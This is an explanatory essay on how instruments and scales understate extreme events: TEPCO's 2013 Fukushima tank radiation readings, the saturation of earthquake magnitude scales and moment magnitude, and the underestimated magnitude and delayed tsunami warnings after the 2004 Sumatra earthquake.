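A meter that can measure stronger radiation is often worse at detecting weak radiation. DW confused the two abilities when it called the new device "more sensitive". When TEPCO repeated its measurements on September 1, it reported gamma levels below 1 mSv/h and added that the needle had not moved. The new device could measure radiation beyond the old meter's limit, but it could give only an upper bound for the gamma rays.

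### What the 1,800 measured

The corrected figure was also easy to misread, this time as more alarming than it was. Several reports said that 1,800 mSv/h would kill a person in four hours, and some said a worker would reach the annual limit in a minute. TEPCO replied on September 1 in *Explanation regarding the high radiation levels (maximum 1,800 mSv/h) found at tanks* (2013).

TEPCO explained that the 1,800 mSv/h figure was the sum of beta and gamma radiation, and that gamma made up only 1 mSv/h of it. Beta rays travel a short distance, and a thin sheet of a metal such as aluminium can stop them, so the company believed it could control the exposure with proper equipment and clothing. The reading came from 5 centimetres above the floor. At 50 centimetres the level was 15 mSv/h, so the higher figure did not describe the whole area.

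TEPCO also objected to press reports that compared the reading of 1,800 mSv an hour with the fatal dose of 7,000 mSv and the workers' annual limit of 50 mSv. Those two figures refer to radiation absorbed by the whole body, whereas the reading was a dose rate for the skin, which has its own limit of 500 mSv a year. The company accepted that the spot needed careful control under the skin limit.

The table repeats the calculation with the level that applies in each case and treats the gamma reading as a rough guide to the whole-body dose.

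| Threshold | Time at 1,800 mSv/h | Time at the applicable level |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 mSv to the whole body (fatal) | 3.9 hours | 7,000 hours, at 1 mSv/h of gamma |
| 50 mSv to the whole body (annual limit) | 1.7 minutes | 50 hours, at 1 mSv/h of gamma |
| 500 mSv to the skin (annual limit) | 17 minutes | 17 minutes at 5 cm, 33 hours at 50 cm |

Other evidence supports TEPCO's account, although the company had an obvious interest in giving a reassuring one. On September 3 its staff covered the joint at the base of the tank with sealant, stood acrylic plates about a centimetre thick in front of it and laid two rubber sheets on the concrete. According to TEPCO's *Ｈ３エリアタンク放射線遮へい試験について* (2013), this cut the reading on the north side of tank 4 from 2,200 to 30 mSv/h. Such light materials would have blocked little gamma radiation.

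The workers' doses support the same conclusion. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in the two weeks after the leak's discovery the highest skin dose on any single tank patrol was 7 mSv, and the highest gamma dose was 0.13 mSv. The skin dose was up from a maximum of 0.4 mSv earlier in the summer but was far below the annual limit.

The drop from 1,800 to 15 mSv/h also fits a small hot spot. By the inverse-square law, radiation at ten times the distance would be a hundredth as strong, or 18 mSv/h. TEPCO traced the hot spots to joints at the bottom of the tanks, at the edge of the packing that kept the water in. It reported in *High Radiation Locations Found at the H3 Area Tank* (2013) that the floor directly underneath was not highly radioactive. TEPCO found no dripping or other trace of a leak there, but the regulator still rated a leak from the tank as highly possible.

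Shunichi Tanaka, the regulator's chairman, blamed TEPCO for the alarm, saying its "misleading information" had caused confusion and fear abroad. He complained that the company had described the hot spots in a unit of potential human exposure, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Tepco data error fanned radioactive leak fears, says Japanese regulator*. The regulator printed TEPCO's readings with a note that it did not guarantee them, and its advisers were teaching the company how to monitor radiation, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *F1 (Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station) Issues* (2013). By October TEPCO's maps of the area gave the distance for each reading, and separate gamma and beta values for those at 5 centimetres, so a reader could no longer mistake a beta reading beside a joint for the level across the site.

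### Why the regulator raised the leak to level 3

The regulator first rated the leak level 1, an "anomaly", on the International Nuclear Event Scale on August 20. It proposed level 3, a "serious incident", the next day and provisionally confirmed it on August 28 after consulting the IAEA, according to The Japan Times' *NRA looks to raise leak severity level* (2013) and World Nuclear News' *Fukushima leak cleaned up* (2013). The reading of 1,800 came three days later.

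The readings of 1,800 and 2,200 also came from area H3, while the leak that the regulator rated was from a different tank, in area H4. The Christian Science Monitor's article treated the two as one, reporting that water from "the tank" had been leaking and that the regulator had raised the severity of the leak.

The grounds for level 3 were the amount of radioactive material released and a weakness in the plant's layers of protection, as Mitev (2013), in *Japan NRA Revises Classification Of Water Tank Leak To INES Level 3*, reported at the time. TEPCO had found 80 million becquerels of beta activity per litre in the leaked water (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). For 300 cubic metres, or 300,000 litres, that gives

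80 million × 300,000 = 24 trillion becquerels,

the total that The Asahi Shimbun's *NRA* reported as the basis for the decision. The regulator converted the release into an equivalent quantity of molybdenum-99, a reference substance, and got several thousand trillion becquerels. Its other concern was that the water had escaped into an area where the design did not foresee radioactive material. Neither ground involved a dose rate, so there is no sign that the meter's ceiling delayed the higher rating or that the wider-range reading prompted it.

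The estimate of the release also had weaknesses. Toyoshi Fuketa, one of the regulator's commissioners, said that the rating was based on the 300-tonne figure and that he wondered "if we can trust data provided by Tepco", according to NS Energy's *Tepco reports radioactive water leakage at Fukushima plant* (2013). The tank had no water gauge, and TEPCO had assumed that it was full. *Fukushima leak may have been overstated* quotes Tanaka as saying that nobody knew whether 300 tonnes had really leaked. The figure for activity per litre, however, was too low. It came from water that had collected around the tank, and a later sample from the tank itself contained about five times as much beta activity. At that concentration, a 300-tonne leak would have released 120 trillion becquerels.

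Ozawa (2013) reported that the IAEA asked why Japan had rated this leak but no other incident since the meltdowns. In February 2015 the regulator changed the rating from level 3 to "not applicable", reasoning that incidents at such a badly damaged plant were not necessarily comparable with those at other nuclear power stations.

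## Why earthquake magnitude scales level off

The radiation meters at Chernobyl and Fukushima could not read above the top of their range. With earthquakes, the limit is usually in the magnitude scale rather than the instrument, so seismologists can compute a magnitude more than one unit too low even from a good record.

### Reading a magnitude from a wave

Charles Richter introduced magnitude in 1935 to compare earthquakes in southern California. He defined it as the logarithm of the largest amplitude, in microns, that a standard seismometer would trace 100 kilometres from the epicentre, the point on the surface above the start of the rupture (Bormann and Saul, 2009, *Earthquake Magnitude*). Each increase of one unit in magnitude means a tenfold increase in amplitude.

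Later scales apply the same recipe to other waves. A seismologist chooses a type of wave and a period, the time that one full oscillation takes, then measures the largest amplitude and corrects for distance. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) uses waves that travel along the Earth's surface with a period of about 20 seconds. The formula in USGS's *Magnitude Types*, a reference table from the US Geological Survey, is

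Ms = log10(A/T) + 1.66 log10 D + 3.30,

where A is the movement of the ground in microns, T the period in seconds and D the distance in degrees of arc. Suppose a station 60 degrees away, or about 6,700 kilometres, records 20-second waves of 100 microns. The first term is 0.70 and the second is 2.95, so Ms is 6.95. Waves of 1,000 microns would give 7.95.

Two other scales use shorter waves. Body-wave magnitude (mb) comes from waves that travel through the Earth's interior, at a period of about one second. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) magnitude (Mj) comes from strong shaking with periods up to about five seconds. The agency can calculate it within about three minutes, according to its *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013).

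Magnitudes calculated with these formulas level off because the amplitude A almost stops growing once an earthquake is large enough. The formulas themselves have no upper limit.

Scale saturation differs from clipping, in which the shaking exceeds the seismometer's range. Clipping was common on older recorders, but seismologists could still estimate a magnitude from the duration of the shaking when the peaks were missing, because shaking takes longer to die away after a larger earthquake. A better recorder prevents clipping but not scale saturation, because a scale based on 20-second waves leaves out longer waves however well they are recorded.

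### Waves shorter than the fault

Slip on a fault starts at one point and spreads at a few kilometres per second, so a large earthquake takes time. Bormann and Saul give a rough average for the duration τ, in seconds, of an earthquake of magnitude M:

log10 τ ≈ 0.6M − 2.8.

An average earthquake lasts about 6 seconds at magnitude 6, 25 at magnitude 7, 100 at magnitude 8 and 400 at magnitude 9. Individual earthquakes can differ a lot from the average. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake lasted 150 seconds, according to *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake* (Lay and Kanamori, 2011).

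Each patch of the fault sends out waves as it slips. Waves with a period much longer than the rupture lasts arrive nearly in step, so they add up to an amplitude that reflects the entire fault. Shorter-period waves partly cancel. If one patch slips ten seconds after another, its 20-second waves are half a cycle behind, so the crests from one patch coincide with the troughs from the other. Okal (*Energy and Magnitude*, 2019) attributes the slower growth of amplitudes to this destructive interference.

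The waves used for Ms are about 50 kilometres long, according to *Quantification of great earthquakes* (1978), so a fault 800 kilometres long spans 16 of them. For an earthquake of that size, the amplitude of these 20-second waves reflects how strongly individual stretches of the fault broke more than how much of the fault broke.

### How amplitude grows with size

Seismologists measure the size of the whole rupture by its seismic moment, M0, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the average distance it slipped. The source spectrum shows how strong the earthquake's waves are at each frequency f (one divided by the period). It is flat at low frequencies, at a height proportional to M0, and falls away above a corner frequency fc. A simple formula with this shape is

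amplitude = M0 / (1 + (f/fc)²).

The corner frequency, fc, is roughly one divided by the duration of the rupture. The length, width and slip of the fault usually increase in about the same proportion in larger earthquakes, so the moment, M0, grows as the cube of the length. The duration grows in proportion to the length, so fc falls as M0 to the power −1/3.

Now keep f fixed, as a magnitude scale does, and let the earthquake grow. While fc is still far above f, the amplitude grows in proportion to M0. Once fc has dropped well below f, the 1 in the formula hardly matters and

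amplitude ≈ M0 × (fc/f)², which grows as M0 × M0^(−2/3) = M0^(1/3).

A thousandfold increase in moment then raises the amplitude only tenfold, or one unit of magnitude. Some rupture models have a steeper spectrum, which falls as the cube of the frequency. In that case the growth of M0 and the fall of fc³ cancel exactly, and the amplitude stops growing. Bormann and Saul report that observed spectra sometimes fall even more steeply.

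The table shows both cases for waves with a period of 20 seconds. For illustration, the corner frequency at magnitude 7 is assumed to correspond to this period. The first column gives moment magnitudes (Mw), which are calculated directly from M0.

| Mw | Moment (Mw 7 = 1) | Corner period | Amplitude at 20 s, square fall-off | Amplitude at 20 s, cube fall-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.032 | 6 s | 0.029 | 0.031 |
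| 7 | 1 | 20 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 32 | 63 s | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 200 s | 9.9 | 1.00 |

From Mw 8 to Mw 9, the magnitude measured at a period of 20 seconds rises by 0.54 if the spectrum above the corner frequency falls off as the square of frequency, and by 0.01 if it falls off as the cube. The cube fall-off gives an amplitude at frequency f of M0/(1 + M0/Mc), where M0 is the seismic moment and Mc is the moment at which the corner frequency equals f. The count rate recorded by a non-paralyzable radiation counter follows the same curve, n/(1 + nt), where n is the true count rate and t is the counter's dead time after each count.

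Geller's *Scaling relations for earthquake source parameters and magnitudes* (1976) uses data on 41 earthquakes to derive a more gradual transition. His model has three durations: the time the rupture takes to run along the fault, the time it takes to cross the fault's width, and the time a single point takes to slip. Each grows as M0^(1/3). As each one exceeds the period of the waves, the slope of magnitude against log10 M0 falls by 1/3, from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3, and finally to 0.

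Much of the ordinary range of Ms lies on the second of these slopes. Kanamori and Anderson (1975), in *Theoretical Basis of Some Empirical Relations in Seismology*, found a slope of about 2/3 for earthquakes of Ms 6 and above, except the very largest. So Ms grows more slowly than the logarithm of the moment long before it reaches its ceiling.

### Where each scale stops

Shorter waves saturate at smaller magnitudes. The onsets in the table are from Bormann and Saul, who give them as moment magnitudes.

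| Scale | Period of the waves | Starts to fall behind | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb (body waves) | 1 s | Mw 5.5 | 6.5 |
| ML (Richter's local scale) | 1–2 s | Mw 6.5 | 7 |
| Mj (Japan) | up to 5 s | above Mw 7.5 | around 8 |
| Ms (surface waves) | 20 s | Mw 8.0 | 8.3 |

These ceilings are approximate. Okal puts the limit of mb at 6.0 for measurements made strictly at one second, and USGS puts it at 6.5, but the highest reported values are around 7. For Ms, Okal gives 8.2 and USGS gives 8.3, but a few reported values are higher, including some for the 2004 Sumatra earthquake. The ceiling for Mj is the least exact. On average, it is within 0.1 of Mw between magnitudes 4.5 and 7.5, and more than 0.5 too low above Mw 8.5.

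The way seismologists measured mb made its saturation worse. In the 1960s the United States set up a worldwide network of seismometers, partly to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. An explosion is over in milliseconds, so its largest waves arrive almost immediately, and analysts measured only the first few oscillations, or later the first five seconds. This worked well for explosions, and even the strongest underground test did not saturate mb. But in a magnitude 8 earthquake the fault is still breaking after five seconds, and the largest waves may arrive much later.

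Bormann and Saul count a short measurement window as a second cause of saturation. By their estimate, a 5-second window can give too low a value above magnitude 6, a 25-second window above magnitude 7, and a 60-second window above magnitude 8. The US earthquake centre lengthened its window to about 15 seconds in the late 1970s and can now extend it to 60. Other centres, including the one that monitors the nuclear test ban, were still using 5 seconds in 2008. A longer window only partly helps, because the waves being measured are still short. Even with the extended window, the US centre has never measured an mb above 7.2.

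A magnitude can also be much too low without being near its ceiling. An earthquake off Nicaragua on September 2, 1992 had an mb of 5.3 and an Mw of 7.6. The fault slipped unusually slowly, which produces weak short waves and a large displacement of the sea floor. The tsunami caused almost 200 casualties. The pinned needle at Chernobyl was a sign that the meter had run out of range, but an mb of 5.3 looks like an ordinary reading from a moderate earthquake, and only a comparison with longer waves could have shown that it was too low.

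### Moment magnitude

The remedy is to base magnitude on the moment itself. Seismologists can estimate M0 from the flat part of the spectrum, using waves longer than the rupture, or calculate it from the dimensions of the fault:

M0 = rigidity × area × slip.

To turn M0 into a magnitude, Kanamori, in *The energy release in great earthquakes* (1977), started from the energy that an earthquake releases. He estimated it as M0/(2 × 10⁴), on the assumption that the drop in stress on the fault is about a ten-thousandth of the rock's rigidity. An older formula by Richter and his colleague Beno Gutenberg already linked energy E to magnitude:

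log10 E = 1.5M + 11.8.

Since the logarithm of 2 × 10⁴ is 4.3, putting Kanamori's estimate in place of E gives log10 M0 − 4.3 = 1.5Mw + 11.8, or

log10 M0 = 1.5Mw + 16.1.

Here M0 is in dyne-centimetres. One newton-metre is 10⁷ of these, so in newton-metres the constant drops by 7, and

Mw = (2/3)(log10 M0 − 9.1).

The new scale agreed well with Ms for earthquakes below about magnitude 8. Hanks and Kanamori (1979), in *A Moment Magnitude Scale*, then compared it with separate studies relating moment to Ms and to Richter's local magnitude. All three relations had a slope of 1.5 and nearly the same constant, so one formula could be used for both small and great earthquakes. People could keep the familiar numbers where the old scales worked.

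Okal has criticized the slope of 1.5 in the energy formula, which Gutenberg and Richter derived from assumptions that modern theory does not support well. The slope affects the magnitude assigned to a given moment, but Mw still doesn't saturate, because it keeps rising as long as M0 does.

As an example, take a fault 500 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide that slips 10 metres on average, in rock with a rigidity of 4 × 10¹⁰ pascals. The area is 10¹¹ square metres, so

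M0 = 4 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ × 10 = 4 × 10²² newton-metres.

The logarithm is 22.6. Subtracting 9.1 leaves 13.5, and two-thirds of that is 9.0. (Lay and Kanamori give a moment of 2.9 × 10²² for the Tohoku earthquake and say that it corresponds to 9.0, but by the same formula it gives 8.9.)

Differences in magnitude are easy to underrate. One unit of Mw multiplies the moment by 10^1.5, or about 32. The gap between the first magnitude for Tohoku, 7.9, and the final 9.0 is 1.1 units, and

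10^(1.5 × 1.1) = 10^1.65 ≈ 45.

An Mw 9.0 earthquake has about 45 times the seismic moment of an Mw 7.9 earthquake. If the rigidity is the same, the product of rupture area and slip is also about 45 times as large.

### Chile, 1960

The southern Chile earthquake of May 22, 1960 is the largest that instruments have recorded. Its surface-wave magnitude was about 8.3, practically equal to the San Francisco earthquake's 1906 magnitude of about 8¼ on the same scale.

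Kanamori and Cipar (1974), in *Focal process of the great Chilean earthquake May 22, 1960*, analysed a record from an instrument in Pasadena, California, that measures the slow stretching and squeezing of the ground. They calculated the records that various faults would have produced. The best match was a gently sloping fault 800 kilometres long, with an area of 160,000 square kilometres and an average slip of 24 metres. At the speed they inferred, 3.5 kilometres per second, the rupture would have taken nearly four minutes to travel the length of the fault, more than ten times the period of the waves used to calculate Ms.

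An estimated moment of 2.7 × 10²³ newton-metres for the 1960 Chile earthquake gives an Mw of 9.55. Kanamori's 1977 paper gives 9.5, the figure still in use. For the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, Hanks and Kanamori list a moment of 4 × 10²⁰ newton-metres and a magnitude of 7.7.

| Earthquake | Ms | Moment (newton-metres) | Mw |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 1906 | 8¼ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 7.7 |
| Chile, 1960 | 8.3 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 9.5 |

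The moments differ by a factor of almost 700. Kanamori had earlier used a moment for San Francisco about two and a half times as large, which still leaves a factor of 270. His 1977 list included three dozen earthquakes between 1904 and 1969 that were larger than San Francisco's.

An Ms of about 8.3 is therefore much like an off-scale reading. Bormann and Saul warn that no formula can reliably convert a magnitude in the saturated range to a moment magnitude, because earthquakes of very different sizes have nearly the same value there. San Francisco's moment magnitude is lower than its Ms, so a saturated Ms isn't a strict lower bound either. This is partly because earthquakes with the same moment can differ in how strongly they radiate at a period of 20 seconds.

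Lasting displacement of the land surface supports the higher figure for Chile. Plafker and Savage (1970) used it in *Mechanism of the Chilean Earthquakes of May 21 and 22, 1960* to infer a fault roughly 1,000 kilometres long and at least 60 kilometres wide, with at least 20 metres of slip. With a rigidity of 4 × 10¹⁰ pascals, even these minimum values for width and slip give a magnitude just over 9.0. The calculation doesn't use seismic waves, so the ceiling of Ms can't affect it. The measurements were published seven years before Kanamori's scale.

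The exact size is still somewhat uncertain. Kanamori and Cipar also saw signs of a large, slow movement that began about 15 minutes before the main shock. Including it would raise the total moment to 6 × 10²³ and the magnitude to 9.8. More recently, *Evidence for a large strike-slip component during the 1960 Chilean earthquake* questioned whether a gently sloping thrust fault can explain all the records, but kept the magnitude at 9.5. These disputes concern a few tenths of a unit, while Ms and Mw differ by 1.2 units.

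### When moment magnitude is also too low

Moment magnitude does not saturate, but an estimate of it can still be too low. If the waves used are too short to lie on the flat part of the spectrum, the analyst measures the falling part instead and calculates too small a moment. This is why a standard calculation using periods of 200 seconds and more gave 9.0 for the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, while oscillations of the whole Earth, with periods above 1,000 seconds, gave 9.3.

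Great earthquakes often consist of several large bursts of slip. A calculation that treats them as a single burst can miss part of the seismic moment and so underestimate the magnitude.

The label "Mw" covers several methods with different limits. USGS lists one that uses waves traveling through the Earth's interior, with periods of about 20 to 200 seconds, and has a normal range of magnitude 5.5 to 7.0. Another, Mwp, uses only the first waves to arrive and is listed for magnitudes up to about 8.0. Bormann and Saul report that Mwp can be up to a full unit too low for very large or very slow earthquakes. The most robust method on the list uses periods from about 50 to 2,000 seconds and has no stated upper limit.

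Even a correct Mw describes only one aspect of an earthquake. Two earthquakes in the same part of Chile in 1997 had moment magnitudes of 6.9 and 7.1. People in a few towns felt the first weakly, while the second caused widespread damage because it radiated far more energy in short waves. These waves are the relevant ones for shaking, even though they saturate as a measure of total size. Okal recommends reporting the radiated energy separately from the moment, or reporting several types of magnitude.

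The main practical drawback of long waves is that they take longer to record. One cycle of the Earth's slowest oscillation lasts about 54 minutes. In 2011 the Japan Meteorological Agency's method needed ten minutes of data, so a moment magnitude normally took about 15 minutes. For the Tohoku earthquake it took about 50 minutes, because the strong shaking had clipped the records of most of the broadband seismometers in Japan. Faster methods have since appeared, but none can measure slip that hasn't happened yet, and a rupture that lasts 400 seconds is less than half over when Mj is ready. Tsunamis can reach parts of Japan's coast within a few minutes, so the agency based its first warnings on Mj.

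## Sumatra, 2004: a magnitude 9 earthquake first reported as 8.0

On the morning of December 26, 2004, a fault ruptured off the west coast of northern Sumatra, and within about ten minutes the rupture spread about 1,200 kilometres north to the Andaman Islands. The tsunami left 227,899 people dead or missing in 15 countries, according to PreventionWeb's *Historical tsunami effects from the 2004 Indian Ocean Tsunami*. Seismologists now put the magnitude between 9.1 and 9.3, but the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii first reported 8.0, which implied a seismic moment 45 to 90 times too small.

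### The estimates in order

The rupture began at 00:58:53 UTC, about 2:59 p.m. on Christmas Day in Hawaii. The warning centre's times in the table come from NOAA (2004). NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, runs the centre and corrected its first account in January 2005 with the help of telephone records. The US Geological Survey's figures come from its retrospective (USGS, 2024). The last figure comes from a Harvard University group that calculated moment magnitudes for large earthquakes worldwide.

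| Time after the rupture began | Agency | Magnitude | Type | Why it was low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 min | Warning centre | 8.0 | Mwp, from the first body waves | Used two minutes of a much longer rupture |
| 17 min | USGS, internal | 6.2 | mb, body waves of about 1 s | Ceiling of about 6.5 |
| 27 min | USGS, internal | 8.2 | Mw, automatic, from body waves | Waves shorter than the rupture |
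| 65 min | Warning centre | 8.5 | Mantle magnitude, from long surface waves | Waves shorter than the rupture |
| 83 min | USGS, published | 8.5 | Ms, surface waves of about 20 s | Ceiling of about 8.3 |
| 4 h 26 min | Harvard | 8.9 | Mw, surface waves of about 300 s | Waves still shorter than the rupture |

Harvard raised its figure to 9.0 the next day. At the time, USGS depended on other groups for an authoritative magnitude, and it adopted the 8.9 only after 6 hours and 13 minutes.

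The Jakarta centre of Indonesia's own agency first registered an even lower magnitude, 6.4 on the Richter scale, according to The Jakarta Post's *The devastating 2004 tsunami* (2014). That scale levels off at about 7, so the first figure from the authority nearest the coast suggested a moderate earthquake.

Seismologists later calculated a magnitude of 9.3 from digital records of the earthquake, so most of the initial error came from the methods used to estimate the magnitude. The USGS, however, describes the instruments as saturated.

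### Two minutes of a long rupture

The centre's 8.0 came from Mwp, a method designed for speed. In theory, the ground displacement in the first body waves follows the rate at which the fault releases its moment, so adding up the displacement over time gives the moment. Leaving aside a factor for the fault's orientation, the formula is

M0 = P × 4πρα³r,

where P is the peak of the summed displacement, ρ the density of the rock, α the speed of the waves and r the distance to the station.

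Kanjo, Furudate and Tsuboi (2006), in *Application of Mwp to the Great December 26, 2004 Sumatra Earthquake*, repeated the calculation with a record from Matsushiro in Japan and also got 8.0. Part of the error came from the assumed wave speed. The method's inventors designed it for stations within a few hundred kilometres, and it used 7.9 kilometres per second at every distance. Waves that reach a distant station pass through deeper rock, where they travel faster, and the formula cubes the speed, so the error in the moment is large. With a speed that increases with distance, the same record gives 8.5.

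The rest of the error is harder to remove. Kanjo and colleagues cite an estimate that the fault released 1.6 × 10²² newton-metres in the first two minutes, which corresponds to Mw 8.7. The total was about 1.2 × 10²³, so even a perfect measurement of those two minutes would have captured only 13 percent of the moment. Ending the measurement after two minutes therefore accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.3 units between 8.0 and 9.3, and the calculation accounts for the other 0.7.

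The rupture was over by the time the first bulletin came out, and using a longer stretch of signal would have helped. The Matsushiro observatory calculated a magnitude of 8.8 from four minutes of signal, using a different formula. But a long window also includes waves reflected inside the Earth, which mix with the first waves to arrive.

The duration of the shaking was also a clue to the earthquake's size, and it did not depend on amplitude. At Matsushiro the high-frequency shaking lasted about 500 seconds, compared with about 100 for the magnitude 8.7 earthquake that struck the neighbouring stretch of fault three months later. An analyst could have measured that duration within about 20 minutes of the start of the rupture.

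### Two figures of 8.5

The centre's second estimate used the mantle magnitude, which seismologists had devised to avoid the ceiling of Ms. It measures surface waves at a range of periods, up to 273 seconds in the centre's routine, and converts each amplitude into a moment. Weinstein and Okal (2005) had just reviewed five years of its use at the centre when the earthquake struck, and added an appendix on Sumatra to their paper, *The Mantle Magnitude Mm and the Slowness Parameter H*. Their 2,197 measurements averaged 0.63 units below Harvard's 9.0, or about 8.4. They attributed the shortfall to interference between waves from different parts of the fault, which weakened the signal at every period they tried.

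The underestimate was smallest for the longest waves, averaging only 0.15 at 410 seconds. Keeping the largest value from each station gave a magnitude of about 8.9, so the surface-wave records could have supported that figure around the time of the second bulletin if the centre's routine had included longer periods.

USGS published its own 8.5 eighteen minutes after the centre did. The second 8.5 was weak evidence that the first was right, because both methods lost amplitude for the same reason. The agreement would have looked like confirmation to anyone comparing the two, since the agencies had used different methods and waves. The upward drift of the figures was more informative. Methods that used longer waves tended to give higher magnitudes, as an analyst should expect when the methods that use shorter waves have saturated.

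### From 9.0 to 9.3

Harvard's standard calculation used waves with periods of about 135 seconds. For this earthquake, the group adapted it to use periods of 300 seconds, but the rupture lasted more than 500 seconds, so even the adapted version missed part of the seismic moment.

Seth Stein and Emile Okal, seismologists at Northwestern University, used the oscillations of the whole Earth instead. The slowest oscillations gave a moment of 10²³ newton-metres, two and a half times Harvard's estimate, and a magnitude of 9.3.

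They first attributed the difference to slow slip, proposing that the southern third of the fault had broken quickly and the northern two-thirds more slowly, so that measurements of 300-second waves missed much of the northern movement. Live Science's *Tsunami Earthquake Three Times Larger Than First Thought* reported this explanation, which still circulates.

Stein and Okal later changed their minds about the slowness. Their 2007 paper, *Ultralong Period Seismic Study of the December 2004 Indian Ocean Earthquake*, used other seismologists' model of the earthquake as five sources, spaced along the fault and offset in time. The model matched the oscillations at all the periods they had measured, with a total moment of 1.2 × 10²³ newton-metres. The moment had appeared to grow with period because waves from different parts of the fault interfered with each other. The rupture's speed varied,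 but it averaged 2.8 kilometres per second, compared with about 1 in the unusually slow earthquakes that produce outsized tsunamis.

The greater length of the rupture has held up much better. Aftershocks on the first day stretched over 1,200 kilometres, and GPS data, underwater microphones and the tsunami itself pointed to the same length. A tsunami is highest at right angles to the fault, so slip on the north-trending part explains the large waves in Sri Lanka and India much better than slip in the south alone.

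NOAA's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami, December 26, 2004* gives the official USGS magnitude as 9.1. Stein and Okal put the usual uncertainty of such figures at 0.1 to 0.2 units and do not consider the choice between 9.2 and 9.3 important. Differences this small did not matter for the warnings, because any magnitude near 9 meant extreme danger across the ocean.

### What the warning centre did with 8.0

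Stein and Okal rate the risk of an ocean-wide tsunami as low below magnitude 8.5, significant above it and extreme from 9. The initial estimate of 8.0 put the earthquake in the low-risk range. Charles McCreery, the centre's director, explained afterwards that "we assumed the damage would be confined to Sumatra", where the tsunami would strike within minutes, according to Democracy Now!'s *Scientists Originally Underestimated Size of Earthquake* (2004).

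The location also misled the staff, as Fryer (2005) described in *Indian Ocean tsunami offers valuable lessons*. The epicentre was at the southern end of the rupture, but they took it as the centre of the earthquake. This suggested that Sumatra would shelter the Malay Peninsula and that any waves would head southwest, towards Madagascar, seven hours away. The middle of the rupture was about 300 miles (480 kilometres) further north, and the main waves went west to Sri Lanka and east to Thailand. Even with the right magnitude, someone who knew only the epicentre could have misjudged which coasts were in danger.

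At 3:14 p.m. Hawaii time the centre issued its first bulletin, which reported no tsunami threat to Pacific coasts. That was correct, and the Pacific was the only ocean the centre was responsible for. By NOAA's unverified estimate, waves began striking northern Sumatra and the Nicobar Islands one minute after the bulletin.

The second bulletin, at 4:04, gave the new magnitude as 8.5 and mentioned a possible tsunami only near the epicentre. Waves had been striking that coast for about 49 minutes and would reach Thailand, Sri Lanka and India about 41 minutes later. By Stein and Okal's thresholds, an 8.5 earthquake was likely to cause an ocean-wide tsunami, though it might not be destructive on distant shores.

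NASA JPL's *NASA Satellite Positioning Software May Aid in Tsunami Warnings* gives the low first estimate as the main reason Pacific warning centres underestimated the tsunami. This is a fair account of the first hour, but it explains less of what happened after the second bulletin. Bill Menke, a seismologist at Columbia University's earth observatory, rejected the excuse altogether in *Tsunami Warning Shame*. He argued that monitoring groups knew within half an hour that a very large earthquake had struck offshore, that such earthquakes very often cause tsunamis, and that this was enough for a warning.

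His argument has force, since 8.0 is a great earthquake. But most earthquakes of that size do not devastate coasts 1,500 kilometres away, and frequent false alarms would have had drawbacks. A timely sea-level gauge reading could have settled the matter, but the centre had none. *The day that changed tsunami science* (Jacobson, 2014) quotes Stuart Weinstein, who was on duty, as recalling that they were "flying blind".

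The staff learned of the disaster from the news. The preliminary timeline, NOAA (2004), put the first reports of casualties at about 5:30 p.m., but in the corrected version Reuters posted its first story at 7:12, more than four hours after the earthquake. At 7:25 a gauge on Cocos Island, an Australian territory, supplied the centre's only sea-level data from the Indian Ocean that day. It showed a wave of half a metre from crest to trough.

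That reading was also a poor guide to the danger, but for a different reason than the magnitudes were. Cocos Island lies south of the rupture, roughly in line with the fault, where a tsunami is weakest. Like the shielded monitor at Three Mile Island, the gauge could be accurate for its own position without indicating much about conditions elsewhere.

### Whom a correct magnitude could have reached

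A correct magnitude was technically possible 15 minutes after the rupture began. As in Chile in 1960, the lasting displacement of the ground revealed the earthquake's size, and by 2004 GPS stations could measure that displacement within minutes. Blewitt, Kreemer and colleagues (2006), in *Rapid determination of earthquake magnitude using GPS for tsunami warning systems*, tested this using only the data that 38 stations had recorded by the 15-minute mark. They compared each nearby station's average position before the seismic waves arrived with its average position afterwards, then looked for the fault length and amount of slip that best explained the changes.

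The best fit was Mw 9.0, with a 95 percent range of 8.8 to 9.1. Ruptures running south fitted badly, so the method would also have corrected the mistake about direction. The highest false magnitude on 90 sets of data from before the earthquake was 7.75. But this was a reconstruction, and no warning centre had such a system running in 2004.

The table shows how long each coast would have had before the waves arrived if the centre's first bulletin had given the magnitude as 9.0. Wave arrival times are from NOAA and IRIS's *2004 Sumatra*, and death tolls are from USGS.

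| Coast | First waves after the rupture began | Time left after the first bulletin | Time left after the second bulletin | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sumatra | 16–21 min | 1–6 min | None | Over 167,000 (all Indonesia) |
| Thailand | 106–120 min | 91–105 min | 41–55 min | Over 8,000 |
| Sri Lanka and India | 106–150 min | 91–135 min | 41–85 min | About 53,000 |

Almost three-quarters of the dead were in Indonesia, where a bulletin at 15 minutes would have come too late for many. But according to IRIS, the largest wave reached Banda Aceh, the main city on that coast, 45 minutes after the earthquake began, so a bulletin that reached people there immediately would have given them half an hour. A warning was more likely to have helped the roughly 61,000 people who died in Thailand, Sri Lanka and India, because an hour and a half is enough time to walk inland.

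Any warning would still have had to reach the people at risk. *Earthquake Source Parameters, Rapid Estimates for Tsunami Forecasts and Warnings* (Hirshorn, Weinstein and colleagues, 2019), written in part by staff of the centre, describes a warning system as having three parts: a warning centre, civil authorities who receive its messages and mobilize the public, and people who know what to do. The Indian Ocean had none of these. Eddie Bernard, who directed NOAA's tsunami research laboratory at the time, told Jacobson that the speed of the warning was not the issue, because "there was nobody on the other end of the line".

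According to Fryer, Thailand and Indonesia both received the second bulletin, so a reported magnitude of 9.0 would have reached officials in at least two of the affected countries. India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives were outside the Pacific system. It is uncertain what officials in Bangkok or Jakarta would have done. The NZ Herald reported that Asian governments conceded they had issued no warnings after the earthquake. An official of Indonesia's agency said it had no equipment that could warn of tsunamis.

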